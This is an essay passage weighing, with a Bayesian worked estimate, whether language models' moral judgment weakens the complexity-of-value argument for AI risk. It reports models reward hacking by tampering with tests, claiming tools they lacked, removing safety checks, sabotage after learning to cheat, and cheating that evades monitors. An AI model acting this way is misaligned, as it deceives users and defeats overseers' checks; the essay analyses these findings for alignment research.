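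Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the result was bad news. He already believed it was fairly easy to make models helpful and harmless, so all he learned was that training can have broad, unexpected side effects. His disagreement with Yudkowsky comes mostly from what each believed beforehand.

Good conduct also seems less unified than the optimistic reading needs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), later researchers found that training on good data can remove the visible misconduct, but that certain prompts can still bring it back. So a model that passes a general test of character may still behave badly in particular circumstances.

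### Why models cheat

One explanation of o3's behavior is that the model doesn't care what the user wants. Another is that its training rewarded the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior gets a high score, so if the scoring in training had loopholes, the model would have learned to look for them. Both explanations could be true, because bad rewards might produce a model that doesn't care. They differ in how far the problem extends and how easily developers could fix it.

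The best evidence for the training explanation is an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same kinds of programming tasks. One copy had a lax grader that missed changes to the tests, and by the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. The other had a strict grader and almost never tried to cheat. Both copies started with the same knowledge of what users want, so the difference must have come from the scoring.

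The pattern across tasks and models fits this too. Cheating is most common where a program assigns a score, as in much of the training of recent models. METR pointed out that its own tests are more like this kind of training than like the training that teaches models to follow instructions. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, closing loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 87.7%. A model that was simply indifferent to what people want would probably misbehave more evenly across tasks.

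Indifference does explain why telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped, because a model that gave much weight to the user's wishes should have responded when told them plainly. But a habit reinforced over a huge number of training tasks may outweigh one sentence in a prompt. So training is probably the main cause of the cheating, and where the habit is strong, the model acts as if it didn't care what the user wants.

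Learning to cheat can also lead to other misconduct. The model with the lax grader scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it was more willing to claim it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks. In a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, models that learned to cheat in the company's own training setup went on to sabotage and other serious misconduct in some tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the other misconduct, though the model still learned to cheat. This resembles the result about insecure code for a class, and suggests that what a model learns from a bad act depends partly on what the act implies about whoever does it.

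Each explanation has a different consequence for the argument that human values are too complex to specify. If models don't care, the length of the description isn't the obstacle. o3's answer of "no" shows that it had the relevant information but didn't act on it, which supports Yudkowsky's view that motivation is the hard part. It also supports Barnett, because o3 judged its own cheating honestly when asked, and a developer could have used that answer to reject the work.

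Training a model on such verdicts is riskier because it optimises the model against a learned score. METR cites evidence that models trained this way can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It recommends using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring, instead of penalising the model for getting caught.

If training rewarded the wrong thing, the failure is closer to that of the Outcome Pump, because the score left out something people cared about. So writing a good objective remains difficult in practice even when the machine understands what people meant. But the missing rule, "solve the problem instead of tampering with the scorer," was short and simple, and o3 could apply it when asked, although the scoring program couldn't.

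The complexity argument therefore still has some force, because every hand-written scorer is a simplified version of what people want. Fixing loopholes one at a time is much like adding patches to a wish, and an 87.7% reduction in exploits leaves about one in eight. Better scorers could include a model's own judgment of whether an answer does what the user wanted, which would use what the model learned in pretraining. This should work best on tasks where people can check the model's verdicts, and METR expects such checking to get harder as models become more capable.

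## A worked estimate of how far to update

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. The inputs are the probability they gave the claim beforehand, called the prior, and two likelihoods, which are how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Evidence that is equally likely either way should change nothing, however impressive it is. Evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is false divides the odds on the claim by eight.

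`probability afterwards = (prior × likelihood if true) / (prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false)`

The evidence is that models trained on text make ordinary moral judgments at about human level, at least where people mostly agree. This bears much more on some of the complexity argument's five claims than on others. Nobody has measured the probabilities below. They are illustrative, and writing them down helps show which ones the answer depends on.

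### Learning a standard, and pursuing it

Someone in 2015 might have given a probability of 0.70 to the learning claim, which is that a usable learned standard of good and bad will not exist before general AI. If the claim is true, good moral judgments from a model as limited as GPT-4 would be surprising, so their likelihood is 0.1. It isn't zero, because a model might do well on tests and still be useless as a standard. If the claim is false, the likelihood is 0.8. Bayes' rule then gives the claim a probability of 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.23, a large drop from 0.70.

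The pursuit claim, that making a system pursue the standard is hard, also gets a prior of 0.70. A network that predicts text will learn what people consider right whether or not anyone can make it pursue that, so the two likelihoods should be close, say 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. They differ slightly because answering a moral question honestly is itself a small example of good conduct. The posterior is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.21), or about 0.67, just below the prior.

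The evidence counts even less against the claim that nobody can write out human values by hand, since nobody wrote these models' values that way. It also counts little against the claim that a small omission can be ruinous, because the models were answering questions, and nothing was searching hard for whatever they would rate highest.

### How much each claim weighs

Multiplying each probability by the share of the whole difficulty that the claim carries, then adding the results, gives the share of the difficulty that someone should expect to face. This overall figure starts at 0.70 whatever the shares are, because both priors are 0.70.

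Soares put choosing a good goal at under a fifth of the problem. If the learning claim gets exactly a fifth of the weight and the pursuit claim gets the rest, the figure falls from 0.70 to 0.58. An equal split lowers it to 0.45, about twice the drop on the same evidence. Barnett's caricature of MIRI's view in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes the choice of values only 1% of the problem. The figure then falls only to 0.66, and a MIRI researcher who held that view could fairly say that almost nothing had happened.

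Adding makes sense if the two parts are separate amounts of work. But if both have to be easy for things to go well without a great effort, the probabilities should be multiplied. If the claims are independent, the chance that both parts are easy nearly triples, from 0.09 to 0.26, but at least one part is still probably hard.

### Which disagreements matter

The likelihoods are easy to dispute. The table changes one of them at a time and leaves the priors at 0.70.

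| Likelihood changed | Learning claim | Pursuit claim | Overall, one fifth on learning | Overall, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Evidence if the learning claim is true: 0.3, not 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Evidence if the learning claim is true: 0.6, not 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Evidence if the pursuit claim is true: 0.7, not 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
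| Evidence if the pursuit claim is true: 0.3, not 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The row with 0.6 for the learning claim is for someone who thinks a standard is usable only if it survives a powerful search. For that person, GPT-4's sensible answers are quite likely even if no usable standard is coming, so most of the update disappears. This dispute is more about the word "usable" than about what models can do. It moves the overall figure by 0.20 with an equal split, more than any other dispute does, but by only 0.08 with Soares's weights.

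The row with 0.3 for the pursuit claim describes the view of someone who treats models' answers to moral questions as conduct, and so thinks the answers would rarely be honest and helpful if it were hard to make models care. Given Soares's weights, this matters more than anything else in the table. Barnett and Soares spent most of their exchange on how hard it is to specify values, but an argument about what the models' behaviour shows could have moved Soares further.

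Evidence about conduct can be added separately. Suppose models' general habit of doing what people ask is half as likely if pursuit is hard as if it is not. The odds on the pursuit claim then fall from 2 to 1 to even. Suppose also that cheating on tasks while knowing the user would object is one and a half times as likely if pursuit is hard. The odds then rise to 3 to 2, a probability of 0.60. The result depends on how typical of future systems one thinks each finding is.

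The size of the update also depends on the prior. Someone who gave the learning claim a probability of 0.95 should still give it 0.70 after the same evidence, and someone who began at 0.30 should now be at about 0.05.

### The genome and the length of the description

The claim that human values have a long description needs separate treatment, because some people think GPT-4 refuted it and it almost certainly didn't.

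A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky had traced human values to evolution, and so to the genome. If he was right, values can't be more complicated than the genome. Gelbart (2013) calculated in *Compressing genomes* that a human genome has about 3 billion base pairs with four choices each, so it takes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The commenter put GPT-4 at roughly a thousand times that size. It's no surprise that a model that large has room for human values, and the evidence is about equally likely whether describing them takes ten thousand bits or a billion. The commenter added that it would be surprising if a model much smaller than the genome represented them accurately.

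Nobody seems to have produced one. Even the smallest model that did well at listing moral considerations has 3 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 6 gigabytes, eight times as much data as the human genome. Barnett answered that his main point was that developers now have a usable function, not that values are simple.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives an upper bound of perhaps ten gigabytes. That would hold the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, some basic biochemistry and some facts about the Earth's climate. From this data, a big enough computer could simulate whole societies and study them until it had worked out what people value. Much of the genome probably has little effect on values, so the true figure may be ten or a hundred times lower.

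An obvious objection is that a genome is not a person. Chance and surroundings affect the shape of a face, and experience does much more to a brain. You also need some way of interpreting the DNA, including the way proteins fold, and this might be more complicated than the DNA. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* has a good reply to part of this. Growth from a seed can't create useful design out of nothing. The video game Minecraft generates a whole world from a short seed, but to get a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify, you would have to search through something like 2^100 seeds. So any useful design in a human being that isn't in the genome has to come from somewhere else.

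People get much of what they care about from their parents, their language and their history, and none of this is in their DNA. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* accepts this and limits the bound to values apart from their social context, so the genome bounds only the inborn part. The bound also holds only in principle, since a description is useless if unpacking it requires simulating every atom in a society.

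The essay therefore also estimates how much a merely capable machine would need to be told, and puts it at about 10^8 to 10^12 bytes. The low end is based on how much reading makes a noticeable difference to parents and zookeepers, and assumes that the machine can already consult a language model. The high end is based on 100 books of 1,000 pages each on each of 100 subjects, and would still fit on a USB stick. The essay presents these figures as guesses. But the low end, 800 million bits, is within the range of a hundred to a billion bits that Yudkowsky said would all be about the same problem.

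The essay is more original on whether a small error would be ruinous. It imagines that people find the ruins of an alien civilisation, including its books, videos and parenting forums, and decide to bring the species back by raising a first generation of children. The foster parents probably wouldn't need to get the aliens' values 99.99% right, since the aliens' own parents weren't that accurate and the children could complain. In most subjects, a small share of the knowledge is essential and the rest is detail. This seems right about parenting, but the essay grants that essentials make up much more of the whole in fields such as security, where an intelligent opponent looks for your mistakes. A powerful search for the highest score is more like security than parenting.

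### Hindsight

A worse problem is that people are choosing all these numbers after seeing the result. They can now easily say that a failure to learn moral judgment would have been likely in 2015 if the learning claim were true, or that they had expected the success all along.

One check is to consider the opposite result. With the likelihoods above, if models had still been hopeless at ordinary moral questions, the learning claim should have risen from 0.70 to about 0.91. Anyone who would have become more worried by that failure must become less worried now that models have succeeded. Someone who says failure would have taught him nothing can consistently say the same of success, but he should then be able to explain why complexity of value was listed among the central difficulties. The check also applies to smaller episodes. Many people became more worried in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing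 chatbot behaved strangely, and they should have become slightly less worried with each later chatbot that didn't.

It's better to use forecasts that somebody wrote down at the time, such as Wentworth's in *Alignment By Default* (August 2020). He gave 70% for learning values and 10% to 20% for pursuing them, which roughly correspond to priors of 0.30 for the learning claim and 0.80 to 0.90 for the pursuit claim. With the same likelihoods as before, the learning claim falls to 0.05 and the overall chance of success rises from 7–14% to 11–21%. Wentworth had expected the good news, so it should have moved him less than it moved people who hadn't. This is only one data point, since few others left figures, and GPT-3 had already appeared when he wrote.

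People also chose common sense as the comparison in hindsight, because the bottleneck had collapsed. Even if they had picked a case from everything researchers have called too complex for machines, before knowing how each turned out, a success would be only one success. Wentworth's argument is a little better here, because he appealed to the many complicated concepts that networks had already learned without anyone defining them.

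The estimate could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the collapse of the commonsense bottleneck has a likelihood of 0.3 if the learning claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. On its own, this would lower the claim's probability from 0.70 to 0.50. Multiplying in the evidence about moral judgments would lower it to 0.11, half of the 0.23 above. But the same models learned common sense and moral judgment from the same text, by the same method. Anyone who has seen a model learn common sense should already expect it to learn ordinary morality, so the second result adds much less than the multiplication implies. The analogy with common sense was most useful around 2020, before there was good direct evidence about moral judgment.

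### What text contains

In one respect, values were more likely than common sense to be learnable from text. People rarely state common sense, as Lenat saw, but they constantly state moral opinions in advice columns, court judgments, sermons, novels and everyday complaints. If text contained enough for a model to learn whether a trophy fits in a suitcase, it was likely to contain enough about lying and queue-jumping too.

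Training text contains hardly anything about situations that nobody has faced. A model can learn from millions of examples that a person shouldn't steal medicine, but nobody has written from experience about whether to copy minds or how to divide up a galaxy. Evidence from everyday questions is therefore strong for similar questions and weakens as the cases get stranger. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* relies on this. It claims that the full set of human values cannot be written by hand and is also "unteachable on-the-first-try", because those values are too weird and complicated. This is a claim about learning, so models' success at learning is relevant to it, but a test of ordinary judgment would give much the same result whether the claim is true or false. The claim matters less to people who only want AI to do limited jobs.

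### Why the world corrects beliefs and not preferences

*AGI Ruin* also gives the best argument for keeping the two likelihoods for the pursuit claim close together. When a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects whatever produced them. Nothing similar corrects preferences, because an objective can agree with what the trainers want on every case they test and differ from it everywhere else.

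Bayes' rule shows why more data needn't help. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is either to get parcels to customers or to collect signatures, and in 10,000 training runs every customer who got a parcel signed for it. Each run is equally likely under either hypothesis, so all 10,000 leave the odds unchanged. But if the robot's map shows a street that doesn't exist, the robot gets overwhelming evidence against the map the first time it tries to turn there.

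Common sense is knowledge about the world. Training corrected a network each time it predicted the next word badly because it misunderstood how suitcases work, and this happened an enormous number of times. Knowledge of what people think is right is also knowledge about the world, since it concerns facts about people. So the collapse of the bottleneck is good evidence that a model can learn a moral standard, but not much evidence that it will adopt one.

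Trainers can correct a model's wrong preferences, but only when they can tell what the right thing to do was. When they can, and the developer rewards the model for doing the right thing in half of its training examples, training penalizes a wrong preference as much as a false belief. This failed for the OpenAI model whose lax grader missed its cheating. The world, by contrast, corrects false beliefs even when nobody is checking.

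Training favours simple solutions, which is why a model that acts smart in training usually acts smart elsewhere. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that this applies less to acting in line with human values, and that the main obstacle isn't confusion about what supervisors want. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the opposite view. It observes that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they judge, and concludes that judging outcomes is probably easy and should extend further than the ability to bring them about. This is a good argument against the learning claim, but it counts the ability to judge outcomes as alignment, so it is weaker evidence about whether a system acts on its judgment.

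MIRI's best example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. *AGI Ruin* calls this the one observed case of such a process producing general intelligence, and warns readers against explaining it away. But it is one case, just as common sense is, and natural selection couldn't inspect its products, ask them questions or change its methods halfway through. Anyone who discounts the commonsense case because it is a single example should discount evolution for the same reason. The likelihoods for the pursuit claim would then depend mostly on what trained models do, especially when their graders can't see whether they did the right thing.
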